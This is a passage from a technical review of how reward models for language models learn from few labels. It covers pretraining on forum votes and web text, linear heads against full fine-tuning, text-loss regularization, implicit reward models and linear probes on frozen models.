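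They tested the result on human rankings of summaries, on choosing the most sensible ending to a description, and on five datasets of ethical judgments. With 500 labeled pairs, the middle stage clearly improved average accuracy for models with more than about a billion weights, but it didn't appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, though less. This is expected if the middle stage reduces the need for labels, since its advantage should shrink as labels accumulate. The middle stage itself used 8.3 million pairs drawn from votes and edits.

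The middle stage exposed the models to more text as well as to judgments, and Askell and colleagues separated the two effects. During the middle stage they minimized

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{pref}} + \mu L_{\text{LM}},$$

where $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the pairs and $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss on the better text in each pair. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives a model that reads the same text but never learns to rank it. In tests with Reddit data, this model did about as well as one with no middle stage. Setting $\mu=0$ gave a model that learned faster from small label sets but ended up worse than the control as labels grew. Only the combination of the two losses helped consistently. The researchers suspect that ranking alone teaches superficial cues such as length and word frequency, and that next-token prediction keeps the model attentive to the language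 itself.

For these models, the gain came from data that already contained judgments. Training on more forum text added nothing, even though the next-token loss used only the comments that voters had favored. General pretraining still matters. Every model had already trained on 400 billion tokens, and the extra stage helped only the larger ones, which suggests that votes are useful only to a model that already represents enough about the text.

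### Why binary pairs transferred better

With a ranked pair, the model has to score answer A above answer B. Askell and colleagues also converted each ranked pair into two binary ones by putting a tag in front of the text. The model had to score A with the tag "GOOD" above A with the tag "BAD", and B with the tag "BAD" above B with the tag "GOOD", so it never compared A with B directly. On average, with 500 labeled pairs, binary pretraining led to accuracy 5% higher than ranked pretraining did, and with 5,000 pairs, 2% higher.

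The proposed explanation is that a model trained on ranked pairs learns a detailed ordering of texts that may conflict with the ordering needed later. If Stack Exchange voters rank a long technical answer above a short one, and the new labels favor brevity, fine-tuning has to undo the old ranking before it can learn the new one. Binary training still teaches the relevant features, but the ordering it teaches is less rigid.

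They tested this with an artificial task. They assigned a random ranking to 676 two-letter symbols, scrambled the ranking with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, and pretrained a model on each scrambled version before teaching it the original. The more scrambled the pretraining ranking, the more labels the model needed, and beyond a certain point it learned more slowly than a model with no pretraining stage. Pretraining on a split of the symbols into top and bottom halves worked about as well as pretraining on a moderately scrambled ranking. The experiment shows that conflicting rankings can slow later learning, but not that Stack Exchange votes and summary rankings actually conflict in this way.

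Askell and colleagues also tried pairs of Reddit comments in which a human wrote one and a language model wrote the other. These pairs transferred better than the usual Reddit pairs to choosing an ending, and somewhat better to summaries, but the results on ethical judgments were mixed. All the wrong endings and many of the summaries are machine-written, so the model may have learned to recognize machine-written text. That would raise accuracy on these tests without teaching the model more about what people prefer.

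### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang and colleagues expanded the middle stage to about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and applied it to Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion weights. They describe their method as following the binary approach of Askell and colleagues, but their stated loss directly compares the scores of two answers to the same question, which Askell and colleagues call ranked training.

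Stack Exchange was chosen after the 7-billion-weight model was trained separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, the model scored 84.4% with Stack Exchange votes, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora. Votes from the mathematics board of Stack Exchange alone gave 83.3%, although the test also covers chat and safety. This transfer from a narrow source fits the idea that the language model already represents many aspects of answer quality and that training on votes mainly teaches it to use them. The transfer could also occur if the model learned a stylistic cue from the votes that works in every subject.

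Wang and colleagues then measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets as training on the 15 million pairs progressed.

| Type of test | What makes one answer better | Effect of more votes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | the other answer contains a planted error, or is off topic or incomplete | loss falls at all three model sizes |
| Objective (6 sets) | it is correct, for example in mathematics, or its code works | loss falls on all six sets for the largest model, on a few for the middle one and on none for the smallest |
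| Subjective (3 sets) | a person or GPT-4 preferred it | loss levels off early or rises at all three sizes |

A natural explanation for the objective results is that forum users tend to upvote correct answers, so the votes and the tests both favor correctness. But a model can benefit from the votes only if it can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, an ability that comes largely from its size and language pretraining. On harder sets, including graduate-level science questions, the 7-billion-weight model's loss rose with more votes, which for this loss means that the model was becoming more confident in wrong choices.

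The adversarial results follow from how the models used style, because a model that relies less on polish is better at rejecting a polished answer with an error in it. Early in training, the models were right on 82% of held-out pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of pairs in which voters preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first kind then stayed about level, while accuracy on the second kind rose slowly with the logarithm of the number of pairs. The models' preference for long and heavily formatted answers weakened as the training set and the model grew, but it remained stronger than the voters' preference.

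Wang and colleagues argue that the same change hurts results on subjective tests because some judges favor long and elaborate answers. They fitted a correction for length, lists, headings and bold text to each test set. With the correction, the largest model outperformed the middle one on two of the three sets and remained slightly behind on the set that GPT-4 judged. The correction made little difference on the set that trained annotators labeled under strict quality control.

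A further experiment supports their argument. For each prompt, they generated 256 answers and kept the one with the highest predicted reward (best-of-n sampling). As training went on, the chosen answers became shorter. On Arena Hard, a benchmark whose automated judge has instructions to value concise answers, the chosen answers kept improving until about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, whose judge has no such instructions, the largest model's choices were best after only 0.6 million pairs.

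Style explains part of the difference between model sizes, but it doesn't explain why subjective loss didn't improve with more votes even after the correction. Wang and colleagues leave this question open but suspect other conflicts between forum voters and the judges. Disagreement among the judges would also set a floor on the loss for subjective questions, though not for mathematics problems with one right answer. Part of that floor may be the agreement cost that Dong and colleagues describe.

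### What forum votes save in later labels

To see whether the votes reduced the need for other labels, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-weight models, with and without the forum stage, on three preference datasets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (about 100,000) and RLHFlow (about 800,000). The table gives the forum stage's average gain in percentage points, calculated from their style-corrected scores on eight objective, three adversarial and three subjective tests.

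| Labeled pairs | Objective, 7B | Objective, 72B | Adversarial, 7B | Adversarial, 72B | Subjective, 7B | Subjective, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 1.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 800,000 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The gains are largest with the fewest labels, as they were for Askell and colleagues. With the larger model, the forum stage plus 7,000 pairs averaged 74.9% on the eight objective tests. Training on 100,000 pairs without the forum stage averaged 72.2% and scored lower on all eight. Training on 800,000 pairs without it did better, at 78.1%. Forum votes thus made up for more than a tenfold difference in labels, although the three datasets also differ in their prompts and in who judged them, so the results don't form a proper label curve.

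This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the votes from the effect of reading millions of forum answers. Askell and colleagues tested removing the ranking loss, and their results suggest that the votes matter more, but they used older models and a different forum. On the subjective tests, which come closest to measuring what people want from a chatbot, the gain was at most 1.4 points on average. Pretraining on fifteen million votes therefore reduced the need for labels mostly on questions with checkable answers.

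### Web text without preference labels

Fan and colleagues used no judgments in the extra stage. They cut mathematical web pages into passages and split each one into a beginning and a continuation. For each beginning, the true continuation counts as the preferred response, and the continuations of the other passages in the training batch count as rejected. The model learns to score the true continuation higher under the Bradley–Terry loss. A batch of 32 passages yields $32\times31=992$ comparisons. A second term in the loss penalizes large scores so that they stay on a similar scale across prompts.

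The extra pretraining used only 11 million tokens, or roughly eight million words. It raised the score of a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B by up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, and by up to 16.1 points on its mathematics questions. These gains are peaks along the training curve, and finding a peak requires the benchmark's own labels. The six subjects also peaked at different times. If they had peaked together, the average gain would have reached about 8.5 points. The gains at a fixed stopping point would be smaller.

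The gain depends heavily on the choice of rejected text. When Fan and colleagues split passages only at sentence boundaries, it fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. They attribute the drop to the batches, which then contained passages from unrelated documents. With mid-sentence splits, many passages in a batch came from the same document, so the wrong continuations were harder to reject.

Statistical theory gives a reason. Li, Fan and colleagues showed for a closely related loss that, when rejected texts come from unrelated contexts, the ideal score is, up to scale and an added constant,

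$$s^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. This score measures how much more likely the response is after this prompt than in general, which amounts to whether the response is on topic. A correct and an incorrect solution to the same equation can be equally on topic and get the same score. In their own work with images, a head trained only to reject captions of other images got 99% of its training pairs right, yet did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model.

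A pretrained language model already estimates $p(y\mid x)$ when it predicts the next token, so much of this score may be available before the extra stage begins. Fan and colleagues ran a relevant control. They used their reward models to train language models to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, and they included one reward model with a random head and no reward training. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved on two standard sets, MATH and GSM8K, by policies with 3 billion and 8 billion weights.

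| Reward model | MATH, 3B | GSM8K, 3B | MATH, 8B | GSM8K, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Pretrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, random head | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| The same model after training on web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork 3B, trained on 26 million curated pairs | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |

On MATH, the smaller policy gained 15.2 points with the web-trained reward model and 13.1 with the random-head reward model, so training on web text added only 2.1 points. The web-trained model did better than the random head in all four settings, but with the larger policy the difference was about a point or less, which on GSM8K is about nine problems out of roughly 1,300. This random head may have happened to favor features that go with correct answers, and another might do worse. A rise in the policy's score is poor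 evidence of what a reward model has learned unless the experiment also includes an untrained reward model.

The training data contained no votes, but the starting models had already received different amounts of human guidance. Qwen's developers had tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to follow instructions, whereas Llama-3.2-3B had only general pretraining. After the same web training, the reward model built on Qwen scored 46.2% on RewardBench 2, and the one built on Llama scored 36.2%. Instruction tuning may not account for the whole 10-point gap, because the two models also come from different families.

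Fan and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-3.2-3B on the same mixture of curated preference data. On RewardBench 2, the plain pretrained model gained 6.5 points, the version with the web-text stage gained 10.4, and the instruction-tuned version gained 13.1. The web-text stage, which used no preference labels, thus provided more than half of the extra gain from instruction tuning. These figures are gains rather than final scores, so the ranking of the finished models also depends on where each one started.

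Most of the web-text stage's advantage came from safety questions, where the gain rose from 8.1 to 24.4 points. On mathematics, the subject of the web pages, it rose only from 19.7 to 21.4. Mathematical web pages contain little about refusing dangerous requests, so the extra stage probably didn't teach the model about safety. It may have made features from language pretraining easier to use when the model was later trained on labels, which would fit the pretraining explanation. But the gains in benchmark accuracy could also come from a change in how the model responds to style.

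## Linear heads against full fine-tuning

The studies of extra pretraining trained the whole network on the final labels, rather than fitting only a head to a frozen encoder. Full fine-tuning fits the head and also adapts the features, and it is usually more accurate on data like the training set. On other data it can do worse than fitting the head alone, because it can damage features that were already good.

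### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyzed this damage in a two-layer linear network. An encoder matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ into features $Bx$, and a head $v$ turns the features into a score $v^\top Bx$. With the training inputs as the rows of $X$, the target scores in $Y$ and a squared-error loss, the gradient for the encoder is

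$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X .$$

Every row of this gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs. Fine-tuning therefore changes how the encoder treats directions in which the training inputs vary but not how it treats other directions, whereas the head applies to every input.

Suppose two numbers describe each answer, with $x_1$ measuring quality in mathematics answers and $x_2$ measuring quality in medical ones. The pretrained encoder computes a single feature, $h = x_1 + x_2$, which equals the true score. All the labeled answers are about mathematics, so $x_2$ is zero throughout the training set. Fitting only the head gives $h$ a weight of 1, which is correct for both subjects.

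When the encoder is trained as well, starting from a head weight of 0, the head weight and the encoder's weight on $x_1$ grow together until their product is 1 and the model fits the labels perfectly. With very small training steps, this happens at a head weight of 0.79 and an encoder weight of 1.27. The encoder's weight on $x_2$ is still 1, so medical answers get only 79% of their proper score. A bad random start can give a much worse result. From a head weight of −2, training ends with a head weight of −1.82 and an encoder weight of −0.55 on $x_1$. Their product is again 1, so the model still fits every mathematics label, but better medical answers now get lower scores.

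This effect occurs because the head and the encoder both change to fit the labels, and the encoder's changes help only on inputs that resemble the training data. Large gradients from a random head, the usual explanation, aren't necessary. The damage occurs even with infinitely small steps and a head that starts at zero, which makes the first gradient into the encoder exactly zero.

For the general case, Kumar and colleagues proved a lower limit on the error for inputs from a shifted distribution:

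$$\sqrt{L_{\text{shift}}}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\;\varphi^2/\|w^*\|)}{(1+\|w^*\|)^2}-\epsilon\right).$$

Here $k$ is the number of features, $w^*$ holds the true weights from input to score, and $\epsilon$ is the error of the pretrained encoder. $\varphi$ measures how far the starting head is from the best one, and $\theta$ is the angle between the directions the encoder uses and those missing from the training data. $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest average squared size of the shifted inputs in any direction. The limit holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't avoid the problem.

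The damage guaranteed by the theorem is small for encoders of realistic size. With 2,048 features, a head that starts at zero and a $w^*$ of length 1, the first term in the brackets is at most 0.0055, so the limit is above zero only if the encoder's own error is smaller than that. The theorem proves that distortion occurs, but experiments are needed to measure how much it matters.

The limit disappears when $\varphi$ is zero, which suggests head-first training. This method fits the head on frozen features and then fine-tunes the whole network. In the example above, the head starts the second stage at 1 and the training error is already zero, so the weights don't change. Kumar and colleagues proved that the method works when the pretrained features are perfect, but a frozen encoder would be enough in that case. They had no proof for imperfect features.

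### What happened in image classification

They then tested the theory on real networks, using six image datasets for training and ten shifted versions of them for testing. In one case, the network learned from sketches and then classified photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| What the labels trained | Same distribution | Shifted distribution |
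|---|---|---|
| All weights, from a random head | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then all weights | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The linear head alone was more accurate than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted test sets. The largest gap was on the sketch task, where the head scored 79.7% and full fine-tuning scored 55.5%. The two exceptions were test sets designed to replicate the original data. The training sets ranged from about 20,000 to over a million images, so small training sets don't explain the pattern.

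The measurements of the mechanism itself are less decisive. When Kumar and colleagues chose each method's stopping point and learning rate by its accuracy on the shifted data, the linear head was still more accurate than full fine-tuning, at 67.1% against 61.3%, as the theory predicts. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The familiar features moved farther, as predicted, but the shifted features moved 89% as far. In the linear model, they would stay fixed in the directions that the training data miss. Head-first training moved both by about 0.001.

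### A direct test on reward models

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on preference data in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They trained reward models built on Gemma-2B-it, a 2-billion-weight language model, using pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets. They tested on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two other sets: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which records human preferences between chatbot answers. The table shows the percentage of pairs each reward model ranked correctly. The "regularized" rows are for a method that trains the encoder while also requiring it to keep predicting text.

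| Labeled pairs | Encoder | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | fine-tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | regularized | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | fine-tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | regularized | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
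| 400,000 | regularized | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, fine-tuning scored 3.9 points higher than the frozen encoder on familiar data and 3.7 points lower on HHH-Alignment, which matches the image results. The evidence for distortion is thin, however, because the two were level on MT-Bench and the scores have no error bars. With 40,000 pairs, fine-tuning was ahead on every test set, and its lead was larger with 400,000.

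With the encoder frozen, fifty times as many labels raised accuracy on Unified-Feedback by only 1.6 points, and accuracy on HHH-Alignment fell. The head had thus learned nearly all it could from the first 8,000 pairs, and its accuracy was still only 62% to 64%. A missing feature produces this kind of early flattening, though the information may still exist elsewhere in Gemma, in a form or at a layer that this head could not use.

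Yang and colleagues describe the head on the frozen encoder as nonlinear, so the frozen rows aren't results for a strictly linear head. The fine-tuned rows probably show low-rank updates to the encoder rather than training of every weight, because they used LoRA in their main experiments, though they don't say separately how they trained the 8,000-pair models.

### Keeping the encoder able to predict text

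The regularized reward model has two heads on the same encoder. One computes the reward, and the other is the base model's original word-prediction head. Training minimizes

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}, \qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_c\mid x)\big),$$

where $L_{\text{reward}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss, $\pi(y_c\mid x)$ is the probability that the word-prediction head assigns to the preferred answer $y_c$ after the prompt $x$, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.1. An encoder update that helps the reward head but ruins text prediction now raises the total loss.

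Even with a weight of 0.01, the text loss is a substantial part of the total because it adds up over the whole answer. If a 200-token answer has a log-probability of −200, $L_{\text{text}}$ is about 20, which adds 0.2 to the total. By comparison, a reward model that guesses has a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.69. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 or to 0.1 gave worse results on the shifted sets than values in between.

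Yang and colleagues derived the term by training a reward model against an imagined policy that seeks high predicted reward while staying close to a reference model. If preferred answers have an average reward of zero, the penalty for that policy's success becomes a text-prediction loss on the preferred answers. The derivation assumes that the reward and the policy share one set of weights. Their method relaxes this assumption by giving each a separate head, so the derivation motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works.

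Regularized models trained on 40,000 pairs outscored ordinary fine-tuning on 400,000. On HHH-Alignment, the scores were 78.7% and 73.4%. On RewardBench, with the larger base model Mistral-7B-Instruct, the regularized version with a linear head averaged 78.3% and ordinary fine-tuning averaged 76.3%. When both used 40,000 pairs, the regularized model led by 10 points on RewardBench, but about 60% of that lead came from the reasoning questions. Scores on those questions ranged from 43.6% to 82.5% across the methods tested, so they are an unreliable basis for comparison.

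Regularization also improved the policies built on the reward models. Yang and colleagues trained reward models on 20,000 pairs labeled by a gold reward model, and used them to pick the answer with the highest predicted reward from up to 405 candidates. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, the selected answers averaged a gold score of about 1.5 under the regularized reward model and 0.5 under the ordinary one.

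With few labels, part of the method's gain probably comes from adapting the encoder to the kind of text it will score, not only from protecting pretrained features. In a further experiment, the researchers computed the text loss on web pages, books and papers instead of the preferred answers. With 40,000 training pairs, this model scored 74.5% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 78.7% for the standard version and 70.3% with no text loss. If the method worked only by preserving general features, general text should have done at least as well as the preferred answers. With 400,000 pairs, the source of the text made little difference. Askell and colleagues had also found that a ranking loss transferred reliably only in combination with next-token prediction. To the extent that the method does preserve pretrained features, it also preserves any biases in them.

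### Training part of the network

LoRA learns a correction to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, whose shared dimension is called the rank. Yang and colleagues used a rank of 32. A low rank limits how many directions the correction can use, but the reward head still starts from random weights and trains at the same time as the encoder. If their 8,000-pair models used LoRA, as their main experiments did, those models' loss on HHH-Alignment suggests that a low rank doesn't by itself prevent distortion.

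Another option is to freeze the lower layers, which hold more general information about language, and train the upper ones. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) used this approach with ModernBERT, a family of small encoders that read text in both directions, and searched for the best number of frozen layers along with other settings. For chat, the best 400-million-weight model froze 26 of its 28 layers, and the best 150-million-weight model froze 2 of 22. For reasoning questions, the larger model froze 12 and the smaller froze 17. A fixed boundary between general and task-specific layers should produce some regularity across sizes, but these results show none. The search may have found settings that happened to work well on one dataset.

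For reasoning, Pan also used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the length and direction of the weight vectors separately, and reports that it clearly beat full-rank training. The larger model trained this way reached 91.2% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, slightly above a 70-billion-weight reward model at 90.6%. But Pan's model receives both answers at once, which the benchmark's normal procedure doesn't allow. Pan left tests of the individual techniques to later work, so it's unclear how much freezing contributed.

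A reward model can also keep learning while a policy trains on its scores. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) freezes the language-model part of the reward model during this stage and updates only the scoring head and a small attention module. The module mixes the policy's last-layer activations for each answer into the vector that the head scores. The original vector's share of the mixture starts at 1 and falls along a cosine curve to a set minimum, so the policy's activations gain influence as training proceeds.

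After each round, the method builds new preference pairs without new judgments by taking several answers to the same prompt and treating the one with the highest predicted reward as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. It then minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss plus a term that spreads the scores within the group further apart. Huang and colleagues report that it beats a standard policy-gradient method with a fixed reward model by 5.2 to 8.0 points in win rate on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2. Because the pairs come from the reward model's own ranking, they carry no new information about what people want, and training on them reinforces mistakes such as ranking a confident wrong answer first.

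### Where the score is read

An ordinary reward model computes its score from the last layer's vector at the final token of the answer. A language model builds each token's vector from that token and everything before it, so only the final token's vector can reflect the whole answer. Li, Fan and colleagues instead averaged over the answer.

Other methods compute the score from the model's word predictions, as Xie and colleagues did with the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For most language models, this difference is a linear function of the last hidden vector, with pretrained weights. A reward model initialized with those weights starts with a meaningful head, which should reduce distortion. Pan found that having the model fill in a blank with the number of the better answer worked better than attaching a new classification head. This fits the theory, but Pan gives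 no scores for the alternatives and didn't test this explanation.

A third method takes the reward from the probability of the answer itself:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before training. This is the reward implied by direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call it an implicit reward model and compare it with an explicit one, which has a linear head. Both can start from the same language model and use the same labels and the same Bradley–Terry loss, so the comparison isolates where the score comes from.

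With frozen features, one training step on a pair with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$ changes the explicit reward of an unseen answer in proportion to

$$h_{\text{new}}^\top\,(h_{y^+}-h_{y^-}).$$

The words in a new answer affect the predicted reward only through the answer's hidden vector. If pretraining gave "Certainly" and "Of course" similar vectors, a label on one also teaches the model about the other.

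The implicit model can fail to generalize to words it was not trained on. Suppose that every answer is one token long, the hidden vectors stay fixed, and training changes only the word-prediction layer, which has one row of weights per token. The loss for the pair "Yes" over "No" depends on the difference between their log-probabilities. The normalizing constant cancels in that difference, so only the rows for "Yes" and "No" get a gradient. The rows for "Sure" and "Nope" never change, so their rewards shift only through the normalizing constant, by the same amount, and stay tied throughout training. Razin and colleagues proved that the implicit model's accuracy on unseen tokens therefore stays at 50% in this setting, however good the features are.

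Longer answers can produce a worse result than a tie, because raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of others that would fit in the same place. In an experiment with four small language models, researchers wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained the models to prefer agreement. Both the explicit and the implicit reward models ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time because they had learned to prefer the paraphrased disagreements.

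In more realistic tests, Razin and colleagues trained all the weights of six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on either chatbot conversations from UltraFeedback or a set of mathematics problems.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | new chat pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | the same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
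| Mathematics | new pairs of the same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | another mathematics benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit models did much better when the wording changed but the subject did not. Good pretrained features improve label efficiency because they let each label cover many ways of saying the same thing. This coverage is incomplete, since paraphrasing and translation still lowered the explicit models' scores on chat by about nine points.

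Implicit reward models trained on chat were ten points better than explicit ones at judging mathematics and code. The theory about wording doesn't explain this, and Razin and colleagues leave the cause to later work. Implicit reward models therefore generalize worse to new wordings and, on chat, to ordinary held-out data, but better to this change of subject.

They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models struggle because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained both kinds of model on finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model couldn't produce any valid routes, but it picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model.

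### When each choice wins

The number of labels at which fine-tuning overtakes a frozen encoder depends on the data the reward model will be used on. For Gemma, it is somewhere below 8,000 training pairs on Unified-Feedback's own test pairs and between 8,000 and 40,000 on HHH-Alignment. For image classifiers, fine-tuning pulls ahead with far fewer labels on data like their training data. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which training only the head could work better with very few examples, but fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class.

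Having few labels is therefore a weak reason to freeze the encoder if the reward model will score only the kind of text it was trained on. The case for freezing is stronger when the model will score other text, such as the unfamiliar answers a policy produces late in training. The new text can also differ so much from the training text that none of these choices helps. The models that Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics were close to chance on chat and code, regardless of how the score was read from the model.

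Freezing also works only if the encoder's features already make the reward easy for a linear head to predict. When Kumar and colleagues replaced a good image encoder with an older, weaker one from the same family, fine-tuning could beat training the head alone, even on shifted data. The frozen Gemma encoder did not meet this requirement on Unified-Feedback, but some frozen encoders do. Pukdee and colleagues fitted linear heads to a frozen Llama model that ranked up to 82% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, although the test labels came from a reward model, which may be easier to predict than people.

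Plotting accuracy against the number of labels for the head alone takes little compute and shows how well a linear head can predict reward from the pretrained features. If accuracy levels off at a low value, as it did for Gemma, the remaining labels are better used to train the encoder. If accuracy is high from the start, full fine-tuning from a random head has little to gain on familiar data and risks damaging good features. Head-first training and the text regularizer are natural compromises for cases in between. Yang and colleagues didn't include head-first training among their baselines, so the evidence that it beats a random head comes from image classifiers, while the evidence for the regularizer comes from reward models.

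## Reward probes on frozen language and vision-language models

A reward probe leaves the pretrained model unchanged, so the number of labels it needs shows how much information about the reward the features already contain. Yang and colleagues tested a frozen Gemma reward model whose accuracy leveled off at 62% to 64% on familiar data. Later probes on frozen models have done much better, but their accuracy depends on the wording of the input, the layer and token the features come from, and the comparisons in the training set.

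### From an input to a reward

The probe that Xie and colleagues built to grade science answers shows the usual steps.

1. Write a prompt that contains the question, a candidate answer and one criterion from the question's rubric (its list of grading criteria). End the prompt by asking whether the answer satisfies the criterion.
2. Run the frozen model on the prompt and keep one layer's hidden vector at the last token.
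3. Standardize each feature by subtracting its training-set mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Fit a linear head to the labels with the logistic loss.
5. On separate development data, choose the layer and the cutoff between "met" and "not met."

World-Env applies a similar recipe to robot video. At reward time, the model processes the prompt once per criterion and generates no text. The reward for a whole answer combines the probabilities $p_j$ for its criteria, using the rubric's weights $w_j$:

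$$R=\frac{\sum_j |w_j|\,p_j}{\sum_j |w_j|}.$$

An answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 on criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2 gets a reward of 0.73. Some rubrics give negative weights to mistakes. Xie and colleagues reworded these criteria so that an answer meets them by avoiding the mistake, which is why the formula uses the absolute values of the weights.

### Label needs of the rubric probe

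The researchers fitted this probe to the language model Qwen3-1.7B, using training sets of different sizes. Each question has two answers and about 7.5 criteria, so there are roughly 15 times as many labels as questions.

| Training questions | Criterion labels (approx.) | Macro-F1 on held-out questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 750 | 0.767 | 0.747–0.785 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 0.805 | 0.787–0.820 |
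| 250 | 3,800 | 0.818 | 0.801–0.834 |
| 500 | 7,500 | 0.828 | 0.811–0.843 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 0.834 | 0.818–0.849 |

Increasing the number of questions tenfold from 100 raised macro-F1 by only 0.029. The curve is flat at a high level, unlike Gemma's, so the features contain most of the information needed to predict the labels.

The sizes given for the small training sets don't count the labels used for model selection. Xie and colleagues report labeling costs starting at $2.91 for the smaller sets. At their price per answer, $2.91 buys about 600 answers, which matches 100 training questions plus the 200 development questions used to choose the layer and cutoff. The probe with 50 training questions therefore probably used about 250 labeled questions. Choosing one of 28 layers and one cutoff makes only light use of the data, but a developer with only 50 labeled questions couldn't repeat the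 procedure as it stands.

The curve may also flatten because all the labels came from GPT-4o. When GPT-5 regraded a sample of answers, it agreed with GPT-4o at a macro-F1 of 0.853. The probe agrees with GPT-4o about as closely, though on a different sample, so further labels might mostly teach it patterns specific to GPT-4o's grading.

It is harder to say how much of the accuracy comes from pretraining, because the study has no control with random weights. The closest substitute is a probe on the first of the 28 layers, where the model has done very little processing. It reached 0.738, compared with 0.833 at layer 16, so a large part of the task is predictable from shallow properties of the text. One of these may be authorship, since every pair contained the dataset's reference answer and an answer from Qwen3-4B, and the reference answers probably satisfy more criteria.

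One test supports this suspicion. The researchers added answers from two other language models to the held-out questions without changing the probe, and macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741. The added answers were judged by the same criteria and doubled the size of the test set, so the reported figures imply that the probe agreed with GPT-4o on about 65% of the new answers, compared with 84% of the original ones.

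### Probing compared with asking

The table gives macro-F1 on the science questions for probes trained on 1,000 questions and for the two ways of prompting the same frozen model for a judgment.

| Qwen3 model | Written verdict | "Yes" against "No" | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

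A probe on the smallest model was more accurate than the written verdicts of a model 13 times its size, so small models contain information about answer quality that their own verdicts don't reflect. Part of the gap may come from a bias toward approval, since the 1.7B model wrongly approved an answer in 34% of its decisions and wrongly rejected one in only 4%. A stricter cutoff might improve such a model's verdicts considerably. Xie and colleagues tuned the probe's cutoff on development data but left the cutoff between "Yes" and "No" at zero, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from this bias and how much from information missing from the verdicts.

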